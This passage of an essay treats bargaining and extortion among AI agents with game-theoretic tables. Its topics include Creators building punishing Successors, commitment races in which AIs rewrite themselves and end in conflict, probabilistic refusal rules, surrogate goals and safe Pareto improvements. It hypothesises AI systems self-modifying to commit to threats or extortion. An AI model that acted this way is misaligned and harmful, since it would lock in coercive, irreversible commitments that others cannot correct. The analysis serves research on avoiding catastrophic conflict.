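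Often the honest reason explains only part of the preference. Suppose a Creator dividing the 10 units has another use for its time, worth 2, and builds a Successor that values an impasse at 4. Nash's rule would give the Creator 6 if it bargained with its real preference, and it gives the Successor 7. If the target accepts a demand for 7 with probability p, the Creator's payoff is 7p + 2(1 − p), which is below 6 when p is below 80%. The target can therefore deter the Creator by refusing less often than it would need to if the whole preference were manufactured, but it has to know how much of the preference the Creator already had.

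### Vengefulness that nobody designed

Natural selection can produce punishers without any intention to influence anyone. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) examines extortion in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same players play many times. An extortionate strategy cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating, while taking the larger share of the gains. The study reports that strategies evolved simply to earn a high total payoff came to selectively extort weaker opponents, although people seem to have trouble designing such strategies.

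Nobody manufactured these strategies, so the rule to ignore manufactured preferences doesn't apply to them as it stands. But they spread because weaker opponents gave way, much as a Creator builds a punisher because it expects targets to yield. If opponents had refused for generations, the extorters would have earned less and become rarer. A single target that meets an extorter today can't change how that extorter came to exist, so for that target the extorter belongs in *s*. A population choosing how its members will behave from now on can affect how many extorters there will be, so for that population many future extorters belong in *t*.

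An evolved desire to punish may still be easier for others to live with than one that was built in. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* suggests that evolution tends to favour a preference for even-handed ideas of fairness, because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands. A person with this preference punishes those who take too much, so others can avoid punishment by taking a fair share. The post warns against expecting the same of artificial agents with values very different from ours, some of which may find the risk of conflict worth taking.

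### Successors at several removes

A Creator may be able to send a punisher instead of becoming one. One commenter in a discussion of Samin's ideas gave the example of customer service staff whose jobs depend on sending people away without a refund and never passing complaints up. The clerk may not care about the customer, and really has no power to give in. Another commenter replied that what matters is whether some agent gains when you give in. An agent that turns itself into a rock but collects the benefits is still an agent, and so is one that sends a rock or a minion.

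The target can usually find the Creator by looking for whoever benefits, but a Creator need not survive to benefit. A zealot might build machines to punish anyone who breaks the laws of his religion, and then die. Nobody benefits when people obey, although he built the machines only because he expected obedience. The target has to ask why each agent in the chain made the next, and keep going back until it reaches one that would have acted the same way if nobody yielded. If the search goes back as far as natural selection, nearly everyone's temper looks partly manufactured, so the target has to stop where its own policy could no longer have made a difference.

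If the Creator can also send its Successor away and stay clear of the explosion, it gets 0 after a refusal rather than −100. It then gains from building the punisher as long as targets refuse less than two-thirds of the time. A target that refused often enough to deter the Creator would lose nearly 67 or more on average each time it met a natural punisher.

### Boulders and animals

Samin argued that a target should respond to a stone with "Threat" written on it as it would to any other threatener, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the response. A commenter objected that you swerve when a boulder rolls towards your car. You also swerve for an animal too stupid to predict what you will do. Agents that want you out of the way therefore have a reason to make themselves look like boulders or animals.

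Samin replied that followers of UDT and FDT do swerve, except to the extent that swerving brings more boulders their way. If a way of making decisions encourages other agents to become more like boulders, you can choose not to decide that way. He added that if some agents could turn into animals, and you couldn't tell why an animal was running at you, you could sometimes put it to sleep with an "anti-animal gun".

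The gun makes the problem easier by giving the driver a third option that is safe for everyone. Someone facing a sincere punisher in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma can only yield or be nuked. The useful part of the reply is the word "sometimes", because a driver who refuses to yield at random can remove the reason for turning into an animal without crashing every time a real one crosses the road.

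Samin later clarified that he counts a boulder as a threat if an agent became one because it expected some agents, among all possible ones, to swerve. In his view, followers of logical decision theories don't swerve for such a boulder, even if its maker never tried to predict them in particular. They do swerve for natural boulders. They also pay their rent if the landlord would otherwise evict them to make room for a tenant who pays, provided they are sure he hasn't altered himself to make it look that way. If a landlord taught himself to enjoy lawsuits so that tenants would pay on time, his threats to sue would not make these agents pay.

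This goes further than the calculation supports. A commenter on the question about nuking rocks described an extorter that expects to meet mostly CDT agents, who give in, and accepts the risk of occasionally meeting a rock or a UDT agent. If such an extorter would have existed whatever you did, refusing doesn't prevent the threat and gets you nuked. Under Samin's rule, you would still refuse, while a UDT agent that estimated *s* and *t* correctly would count this extorter in *s* and might yield.

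The rule makes more sense for a large group. In the illustration, once about 2% of targets refuse, nobody gains by building a punisher, even one meant for the other 98%. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that agents who expect to be threatened as often as they threaten have a common interest in making extortion harder, but that each is tempted to leave this to others. A target that refuses a punisher built with other people in mind helps make extortion harder, and may lose 100 by doing so. If enough similar targets reason as it does, they will refuse too, and a UDT agent can take into account the punishers that all of them prevent.

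Even then, the policy prevents a punisher only if the Creator takes account of refusals before building it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives a reason to doubt that one can rely on this. A target that refuses all manufactured punishers does not let its policy depend on what the Creator does, because otherwise the Creator could exploit it. The Creator may reason in the same way and build its punisher without finding out how targets will respond, in the hope that many will comply with a demand they can't change. The Successor's preference is still manufactured, but refusing then has no effect on whether the Successor exists.

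## Two agents that commit at the same time

A Creator that builds a punisher without finding out how others will respond may meet another Creator that has done the same. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains how this could happen. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to anyone credibly committed to a threat. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have done. If two of them do this without knowing of each other's commitments, they may be stuck with conflicting demands.

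In Chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out the window while the other driver is watching makes him yield. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who keeps her wheel gets 2 if the other driver keeps his, since both then yield, and 1 if he throws his out. A driver who throws hers out gets 3 if he keeps his and 0 if he doesn't. Throwing it out is therefore better if she thinks there is less than a 50% chance that he will do the same. If each driver puts that chance at 40%, both will throw out their wheels and crash.

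### Two successors that each want 60%

Manufactured preferences can conflict in the same way. Suppose two Creators will divide 10 units of a resource, and neither gets any unless they agree. Each can send a flexible Successor, which takes the best deal available, or a fixed one, which would rather get nothing than accept less than 6.

| | Other Successor is flexible | Other Successor is fixed on 6 |
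|---|---|---|
| Own Successor is flexible | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Own Successor is fixed on 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If a Creator can see that the other Creator's Successor is fixed, it sends a flexible one and gets 4. If it can't see the other Successor, and q is the chance that it is fixed, the expected payoff is 6(1 − q) from sending a fixed Successor and 5(1 − q) + 4q from sending a flexible one, so a fixed one is better if q is below 20%. Two Creators that each put q at 10% therefore both send fixed Successors, and nobody gets anything. The Successors don't regret this, since both prefer it to an equal split, but each Creator would have got 5 if both had sent flexible Successors.

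The race is more attractive when the fixed Successors demand more. If they insist on 9, a Creator whose flexible Successor yields gets only 1, so it risks little by sending a fixed Successor instead. Sending a fixed one is then better as long as q is below 80%.

Commitments can lead to conflict even when neither agent is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than Nash's rule allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each bargainer the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

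The two rules can give similar results. When the risk-averse AI and its risk-neutral Counterparty divided the computing time, Nash's rule gave the AI a third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it about 38%, the share x at which its utility, √x, equals the Counterparty's, 1 − x. If each side insists on the rule that favours it, the AI claims 38% and the Counterparty 67%. These claims exceed the available time by about 5%, so both sides get nothing.

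### Why thinking first can mean moving second

Kokotajlo stresses that whether an agent moves "first" depends on what it knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. Suppose one Creator will choose its demand in March and another in June, and they never exchange a message. In February the March Creator studies how the June Creator makes decisions and works out that it will demand 6. The March Creator's best reply is to demand 4, so it effectively moves second even though it acts three months earlier.

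If the June Creator could foresee all this, it had a reason to be the kind of agent that demands 6. The March Creator might therefore have done better to settle on a demand in January, before it understood the other side. Real agents can't think through everything at once, so they have to decide how long to reason before they commit. They would all benefit from everyone reasoning for longer, but each is tempted to stop early.

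Becoming updateless is a large commitment of this kind. An agent that adopts UDT today uses its present beliefs to decide how it will respond to everything it may later observe, including situations it has never considered. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once.

Suppose, in the illustration, that an agent becomes updateless while believing that 90% of others will read its policy and adapt to it, accepting 4 if it never yields and demanding 6 if it yields. It believes the other 10% will demand 6 regardless. Never yielding then has an expected value of 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, and yielding to fixed demands is worth 4, so the agent commits never to yield. If it meets another agent that reasoned the same way, both get nothing.

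The agent could try to add an exception for the case where most others turn out to act the same way whatever it does. But others would then have a reason to pretend to be like this, and the agent has to write the exception before it knows how well they can pretend. Kokotajlo says he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad he couldn't really commit to anything.

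### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. Suppose two players are dividing $10, he considers $5 each to be fair, and the other player demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. If p is the probability that he agrees, the demand earns the other player 6p on average, and

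**6p < 5 when p < 5/6, or about 83%**

The other player therefore does slightly worse by demanding $6 than by asking for $5, and committing earlier doesn't help. For a demand d, the probability of acceptance must stay below 5/d. The target in the previous section that accepted just under 5/7 of the demands for 7 followed the same rule.

| Demand | Accept with probability just under | Demander's average, just under | Target's average, about |
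|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The target gets nothing when it refuses a demand, so it does better by refusing unfair demands only as often as it must to deter them. One reader of Samin's account of the rule had thought of accepting a given fraction of the money with a probability equal to that fraction. This also makes an equal split the demander's best choice, but the target would then accept an offer of $4 out of $10 only 40% of the time, instead of 83%.

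In *planecrash*, children learn the rule by dividing 12 sweets. An adult repeats that refusing is not retaliation, since the other child may have made an honest mistake about what was fair, especially in a version where one child has to work harder for the sweets. The refusals only ensure that nobody gains by exaggerating. For the same reason, the children reduce the probability of accepting a little further as the demand grows, so that a larger demand always earns less on average than a smaller one.

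The target also has to consider what the demander can do after a refusal. Yudkowsky already made this point in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), an earlier version of the idea without the random refusals. Suppose a demander that fails to get $6 can try once more with a second target who follows the same rule. The demander then succeeds about 97% of the time and averages $5.83. The demand becomes unprofitable only if each target accepts less than about 59% of the time.

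### Swerving 97% of the time

Samin applied the rule to a version of Chicken with a much worse crash. His payoffs, with the Creator's first, are:

| | Counterparty swerves | Counterparty goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Creator swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Creator goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who goes straight. Each would then average half of 5 − 1, which is 2, and Samin treats this as the fair result. Suppose that the Counterparty instead commits to going straight, and the Creator swerves with probability p. The Counterparty averages 5p − 100(1 − p), and

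**5p − 100(1 − p) < 2 when p < 102/105, or about 97.1%**

If the Creator swerves 97% of the time, the Counterparty averages 1.85, so it would have done better to toss the coin. The Creator averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving but far better than the −100 it would get by never swerving.

A small risk of refusal is enough here because the committed driver would lose so much in a crash. If it would lose only 10, the Creator would have to swerve less than 80% of the time. If the Counterparty had sent a Successor to drive and would lose nothing in a crash, the limit would be 40%. The Creator therefore needs a good estimate of what the other side stands to lose. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, but following that advice could be disastrous if the other driver has already committed.

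As with refusing punishers, the 3% risk of a crash deters nobody if the other side commits without considering it.

### When they disagree about what is fair

Two agents that follow Yudkowsky's rule can still fail to agree if they have different ideas of fairness, but they no longer lose everything. Suppose each thinks it deserves 6 of the 10 units, and one proposes to keep 6. The other thinks the proposer deserves only 4, so it accepts with probability just under 4/6. They reach a deal just under two-thirds of the time, whereas the two fixed Successors never did. The table gives the results for larger and smaller disagreements.

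| Each thinks it deserves | Chance of a deal | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 82% | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |

The rule therefore works well when the disagreement is slight. Suppose the risk-neutral side in the dispute over computing time claims the 67% that Nash's rule gives it, and the other side thinks the risk-neutral side deserves 62%. They then reach a deal nearly 93% of the time instead of going to war.

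Large disagreements about fairness still waste most of the resource. One of Samin's readers pointed out that real choices are far more complicated than dividing a sum of money, so ideas of fairness could differ enough to make the rule almost as bad as never giving in. The agents could revise their ideas of fairness after frequent refusals, but the reader worried that this would make them exploitable again, because others could refuse fair offers to teach them to accept less.

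A critic of Yudkowsky's reply raised a similar difficulty. The rule gives the other side a reason to adopt your idea of fairness, but the other side can do the same to you. An agent that considers $6 its fair share could punish people more the further their idea of fairness falls short of its own. If you respond to incentives, you will come to agree that it deserves $6. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would compete in this way, and said he would refuse an opponent that did. The critic answered that refusing would also hurt Yudkowsky, and that most such agents might not share his view of how to reason.

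In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that wanting to avoid conflict doesn't settle how to divide the gains. Two agents can agree that a fight would be wasteful and still insist on different peaceful outcomes. He sees no strong reason to expect that advanced AIs will decide how to bargain similarly enough to make compatible demands. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to the arguments others give for that view.

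### Whether updatelessness solves the problem

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that advanced AIs won't necessarily avoid commitment races by being updateless, though some people expect them to. An agent whose action depends on what the other side does can always choose the best response, but the other side can exploit this. An agent that ignores what the other side does is harder to exploit but risks conflict. Soto argues that an updateless agent has to make this trade-off using its prior, so two agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

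In the example of the agent that never yields, the best policy depends heavily on the agent's prior. If *s* is the share of others that demand 6 regardless, never yielding is worth 6(1 − *s*) and yielding to fixed demands is worth 4, so never yielding is better if *s* is below a third. An agent whose prior puts *s* at 10% therefore never yields, and one whose prior puts it at 50% yields. When they meet, the first gets 6 and the second gets 4. When two agents that never yield meet, both get nothing, even though each followed the policy that was best by its own prior.

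Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to new facts as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said his description of such agents as scared to learn was a caricature. An updateless agent can discover that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel and keep going anyway. But its policy for responding to that discovery still depends on its prior.

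One of Soto's readers suggested an agent that is updateless about what it observes but updates on what it works out by reasoning. This agent would never have a motive to stop thinking, and it would still pay in counterfactual mugging. But it would yield if it worked out that its opponent was going to be stubborn, which gives opponents a reason to be stubborn. Soto thought that all advanced agents might decline to exploit each other's reasoning in this way, but he didn't consider it very likely. Agents that committed early, with very different priors, might never agree to this restraint.

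He also does not think that greater intelligence is certain to help. A more capable machine can beat a human at Go more easily, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining with an equal may be similar, since both sides get better at finding agreements and also at finding ways to take a little more for themselves.

### Whether any simple rule is enough

Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably handle these cases well. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's rule isn't consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, because a cowardly agent facing a demand for $6 would take the $4. He worries that people will build AIs that are consequentialist in this sense, or that an immature AI will pick up the idea and commit itself before it knows better.

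Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. He thought the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, or that they mix racing and cooperation in some messy way.

Kokotajlo also suspects that no simple rule in the same family as CDT and UDT would do well in a realistic world, where many different agents learn about each other and rewrite themselves over a long period. Most humans might do better there than the best simple rule. He recommends considering other kinds of decision-maker, such as a wise person with good tools and plenty of time.

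He also suggests an ordinary agent with a built-in refusal to do anything it recognises as letting itself be exploited. The refusal only protects against exploitation that the agent recognises, and an opponent that could simulate the agent might search for a form it would miss. The agent also remains exposed to sincere punishers like those in the previous section.

He also suggests that an AI could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it understands bargaining better. This keeps it from being drawn into a race while it is ignorant, but only if others will wait or cannot yet predict it. One participant in the discussion similarly wanted people to leave the choice of demands to more capable AIs and concentrate first on installing safeguards, such as safe Pareto improvements.

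Kokotajlo sees some grounds for optimism. Racing is attractive when most others are cowards, as the thresholds for *q* and *s* show, and a Creator that expects to meet many agents with defences against bullying has reason not to race. He notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. But two Creators that meet for the first time may have no government to suppress bullying.

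### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents do not need to rush to commit. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before its reasoning becomes too elaborate for the other side to follow. Neither deadline is close, so both sides can think for as long as they need and then commit without seeing each other's commitments.

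Commitments made this way can still overlap, so the post proposes a limited punishment. Suppose two agents dividing a pie each commit to taking 51%. Each will destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. The first step reduces both to 49%. Each is now 2 points short and destroys another 1% of the pie, which leaves both with 48%, and so on until they reach 47%.

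The second part of the punishment is necessary because without it an agent would lose nothing by exaggerating its demand. An agent that demanded 70% would get it from anyone who had asked for only 30%, and would still keep 49% if it met an agent that had asked for 51%.

The proposal protects only agents whose demands are nearly compatible. If each demands d per cent, where d is at least 50, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent. Two agents that insist on 60% get 20% each, while the fixed Successors got nothing. If both demand about 67%, they get nothing either. The post assumes that highly intelligent agents will guess each other's demands well, an assumption that Soto and DiGiovanni doubt.

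Its other assumption is that agents can avoid finding out about each other too soon. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed a simple way to do this in Chicken, which is for a driver to wear a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither gains by throwing out the wheel, because the other wouldn't see it. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself like a commitment, since the driver chooses to act on her prior beliefs, and that the other driver can still see her. An agent that reasons about others may also have trouble avoiding this knowledge, because thinking about what they are likely to do can reveal their commitments.

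The 2025 post's author soon recognised this difficulty and then found a second, which he called potentially fatal. Suppose an agent makes an exception for opponents that committed to an ultimatum before they could have known about the exception, and yields to them to avoid a fight. This seems to be an improvement, because the exception excludes everyone who was influenced by it and so doesn't encourage anyone to issue ultimatums. But if enough agents reason this way, an agent that commits early and in ignorance wins after all, and the race may start again. The author still thought that limited punishment might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

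Agents can also make their commitments depend on each other. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, each agent bargains through a program that receives information about the other's program, so it needn't either make a rigid demand or give in to whoever committed first. For example, a program could ask for 6 from a flexible opponent and settle for 5 with one that would do the same. This works if the programs can read each other and were written to recognise compatible offers. Kokotajlo replies to such proposals that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and someone has to decide which exceptions to include. While deciding, an agent may realise that a certain opponent will threaten it regardless, and a cowardly agent will then make an exception for that one.

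### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal would let agents withdraw their commitments. Agents would register their commitments with an institution they all trust, such as an international body or a public blockchain. The institution records when it receives each commitment, which becomes binding only after a fixed time. Before then, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment becomes binding later than the other agent's.

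In the proposal's example, Alice and Bob play Chicken. A crash is worth −100 to each of them, driving straight while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20. They have three minutes before they collide, and commitments become binding after one minute. One second after the start, Alice commits to driving straight. Bob does the same a second later, without having seen her commitment. They would crash if there were no delay before commitments became binding. The delay lets Bob submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't", while Alice, who committed first, has to make a decision that doesn't depend on his. She keeps her commitment, and he swerves.

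The decisions have to stay sealed because if agents could reveal them early, they would start a new race to do so. The rules let anyone who learns a decision too soon cancel the commitment, so Alice has a strong reason not to tell Bob what she has decided.

A further rule lets both of them do better. Bob can offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, declare publicly that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he gets −1 instead of −20. Alice can safely accept if she lets her decision depend on whether he keeps this second commitment.

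Whoever commits first still has an advantage, so agents still have a reason to hurry, but a collision between hasty commitments no longer has to end in disaster. For a CDT agent in Bob's position, withdrawing if Alice doesn't is never worse than insisting on driving straight, since his sealed decision can't affect hers. But if Alice can predict Bob's policy, he might frighten her into withdrawing by having a policy of driving straight even if he commits second. An updateless Bob might adopt that policy, but an updateless Alice might refuse to be frightened. The proposal therefore works only if most agents accept that whoever committed second should give way.

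The proposal also requires that committing outside the institution be harder or less convincing. If Alice can rewrite her own preferences in private and prove that she has done so, she has no reason to use an institution that makes her wait. The proposal relies on agents using the institution because everyone else does, and perhaps on penalties for agents that bypass it. Even then, Alice could announce her decision and have a trusted agent seal it for her, which would make the announcement credible without breaking the seal.

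For manufactured preferences, the delay has to come before the Creator makes the change. A Successor that already wants 6 or nothing will confirm its demand when given the chance to withdraw it. The two Creators in the illustration would have to register their plans, wait to see whether the demands conflict, and only then build their Successors. Creators that never communicate, and know each other only by reasoning about each other, can't do this because they have nowhere to register their plans.

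## Giving oneself a harmless goal for threats to aim at

Delays and random refusals can make many threats unprofitable, but they don't stop a threatener who has already committed to a threat and carries it out. The target may still be able to influence what the threatener attacks. If the target acquires a new goal that it would once have thought pointless, and cares enough about that goal, threateners may attack it instead of what the target originally valued.

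Researchers call the added goal a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Here the Creator is the target of threats, the Successor is the same target after it adopts the surrogate goal, and the Counterparty is the threatener.

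### The platinum sphere

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Before he does, she gives herself a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If U is her original utility function and V represents the aversion, her new utility function is

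**U′ = U + V**

Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If Alice refuses to pay and he makes it, she is horrified, but nothing bad has happened according to U.

Suppose Alice loses 10 units of utility if she pays and 100 if she dies. She mistakes one threat in ten for a bluff and refuses to pay, and Bob always carries out his threat when she refuses. She then loses an average of 19 per death threat, 9 from payments and 10 from the risk of death. If Bob threatens the sphere instead, she loses only the 9, as measured by U. She still pays as often, and Bob still gets richer. Baumann accepts this, since the change is meant only to prevent the worst outcome and Alice can combine it with other defences.

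For this to work, Alice must dread the sphere about as much as death, so that she gives in to Bob just as often. The aversion also shouldn't affect the rest of her life, and it normally won't, because platinum spheres of this size don't occur naturally. She could limit the aversion to spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but then she would have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers.

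The new goal also has to be independent of the old one. An aversion to murder would be useless, because Bob could violate both goals by killing her. Even if she is averse to the sphere, he might threaten both to make it and to kill her, to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests an aversion that grows without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that Bob could add pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead.

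### Keeping the threatener interested

Bob will threaten to make the sphere only if that serves him at least as well as threatening death. Suppose killing Alice would lower his payoff by 20, mostly because he might go to prison. A death threat brings him 9 in payments and loses him 2 on average, for a net gain of 7. He will switch to threatening the sphere if making it would lower his payoff by less than 20. A real sphere of this size would contain nearly 900 kg of platinum, worth tens of millions of dollars, so most extortionists would do better by threatening death.

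If threats against the surrogate are too easy to carry out, it can attract threats that would not otherwise be made. Suppose a more timid extortionist would lose 100 by killing Alice. He leaves her alone, because threatening her life would lose him 1 on average. If making a sphere would lose him only 50, he would gain 4 on average by threatening to make one, and Alice would lose 9.

Baumann therefore wants the change to leave threats exactly as profitable as before. If threats became less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting surrogate goals. They would target the original goal, because only a threat to that goal could deter Alice while she was still deciding. Since new mines could make platinum cheap, he suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does.

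If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while the sphere frightens only Alice, so Bob may prefer the death threat. The relatives could all learn to dread the same sphere, but then those who cared less about Alice might end up paying to prevent spheres meant to threaten her.

Baumann also describes a bolder version, in which Alice learns to dread something she would originally have welcomed. If she chose the opening of a new hospital, Bob would have to build one to carry out his threat whenever she refused him. She would have to dread only hospitals built for that purpose, or she would oppose other new hospitals too. Baumann thinks this version is especially fragile.

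### Whether Alice would keep the new goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the new preferences would not be stable. Once Alice dreads the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself from threats to make it. She might adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, or remove her aversion. Baumann replied that she could also make herself care about keeping her new utility function.

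An agent that follows UDT may not need to change its preferences. If Bob can predict its policy, the agent can treat a threat to make the sphere as seriously as a threat to its life, because this policy gives Bob a reason to keep threatening to make the sphere instead of threatening its life. The agent then pays Bob to prevent something it doesn't mind, much as the FDT traveller pays the driver after reaching town. A CDT agent wouldn't pay unless it minded the sphere, so it has to acquire the aversion before Bob decides what to threaten.

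If refusing to give in would stop Bob from making threats at all, an updateless agent does better to refuse. A surrogate goal is more useful against threateners who would threaten the agent anyway, or who misjudge whether it will refuse.

### Limiting how bad things can seem

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, had earlier proposed a simpler change. The agent picks a level of utility, B, so low that the world would fall below it only if somebody deliberately arranged this. It then treats everything worse than B as exactly as bad as B:

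**U′ = the larger of U and B**

Suppose B is −100 and an extorter could push U down to −1,000. After the change, a threat of −1,000 is no worse for the agent than a threat of −100, so the extorter has less leverage and no reason to do the extra damage. But it can still threaten −100, and if it carries out that threat, the harm is real by the agent's original preferences, whereas the platinum sphere would have been harmless.

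The agent also stops caring whether a disaster is at −100 or −1,000, so it would do nothing to keep one from getting worse. Armstrong's second version makes B the worst possible level. It ranks everything below B as less bad than B but keeps those levels in the right order, so an agent at −500 still prefers −400. The agent has strange preferences close to B, but it should almost never be there.

Because either version makes threats less profitable, it could provoke the punishment that worried Baumann.

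### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises surrogate goals to conflicts in which both sides make demands. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, have discovered oil in the desert between them. Each can demand the desert or hold back, and can do either with or without an army. This table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

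| | Armed demand | Armed restraint | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Armed restraint | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Unarmed demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed restraint | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Both commissions will raise armies, since being armed is better whatever the other side does. The parliaments don't know what the commissions will do after that, and if both sides are armed and make demands, there will be war.

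The parliaments could agree to divide the oil in advance, but each may expect its own commission to win the whole desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that they change the commissions' instructions instead. Both commissions must stay unarmed, and each must rank the outcomes according to this table:

| | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed restraint | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

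Only the first entry is false. When two unarmed leaders both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1, but the commissions must treat this as if it were war. They therefore have the same reasons to hold back as before, but a clash between them does no damage.

The false entry is necessary because, if the commissions knew that a clash was worth 1 to each country, both would always demand the desert. Each country would then get 1, even one that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2.

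### Why nobody ends up worse off

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. If Π(G) is the outcome the delegates would reach in the original game G, and Π(G′) the outcome they would reach in the new game, then G′ is an SPI on G when

**u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player, with certainty**

where u gives the original players' payoffs. The word "safe" means that they don't need to know how likely each outcome is. They do need to make two assumptions about their delegates:

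- Delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such an option doesn't change how they play.
- If two games without such options differ only in their labels and in the scale of each player's payoffs, delegates play them in the same way.

By the first assumption, the commissions would play the original game as if the unarmed options didn't exist. What remains has exactly the same numbers as the new game, so by the second assumption, a commission that would have made an armed demand now makes an unarmed one. Each original outcome therefore has a counterpart:

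| Without the change | True payoffs | With the change | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, armed | −3, −3 | Both demand, unarmed | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | Both hold back | 1, 1 |

For each outcome of the original game, a correct list of this kind gives every outcome that the delegates might reach in the new game instead. The general theorem is that the new game is an SPI if and only if there is a correct list in which no replacement is worse for any player than the outcome it replaces.

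If there is such a list, the delegates reach one of the listed replacements for whatever outcome they would have reached in the original game, so nobody is worse off. Conversely, if the new game is an SPI, we can list, for each original outcome, every outcome of the new game that is at least as good for everyone. This list is correct because an SPI never makes anyone worse off, so the delegates always reach one of the listed outcomes. The theorem mostly restates the definition, and most of the difficulty is in showing that delegates would treat the two games alike.

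In the one equilibrium where both commissions behave identically, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1 in 16. Each country then averages 0.75 without the change and 1 with it.

Both assumptions can fail. A commission that can make commitments of its own might not play as the first assumption requires. Labels can also matter because, as Schelling observed, people often coordinate on whichever option stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the description of the game should include any such relevant context. They also show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining delegates who own a book with one page for each kind of game. Each delegate removes the bad options from a new game, finds the matching page and follows the advice there, whatever the options are called.

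### Changing only one delegate

Only Alice changed her preferences, and SPIs can be one-sided too. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. Both players do better if the robots work on the same project, but they disagree about which project is better. Robot 1 can also steal from a shared resource, and robot 2 can guard it, at a cost to both players. By default, robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards.

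Player 1 can build a robot that never steals and that values each combination of projects the way a thief under guard would have. Robot 2 no longer has a reason to guard the resource, and the robots choose their projects as before.

| Projects of robots 1 and 2 | Payoffs with theft and guarding | Robot 1's new utility | True payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 2 | 3, 5 |
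| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 4 | 5, 3 |

Player 1 could be greedier and send an honest robot that always works on project 2. Player 2's best reply would give player 1 a payoff of 5 and itself 3. But player 2 might have got 4 by default, so it might have committed itself to resisting such tricks, though it has no reason to resist a change that cannot hurt it.

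### Programs that read each other

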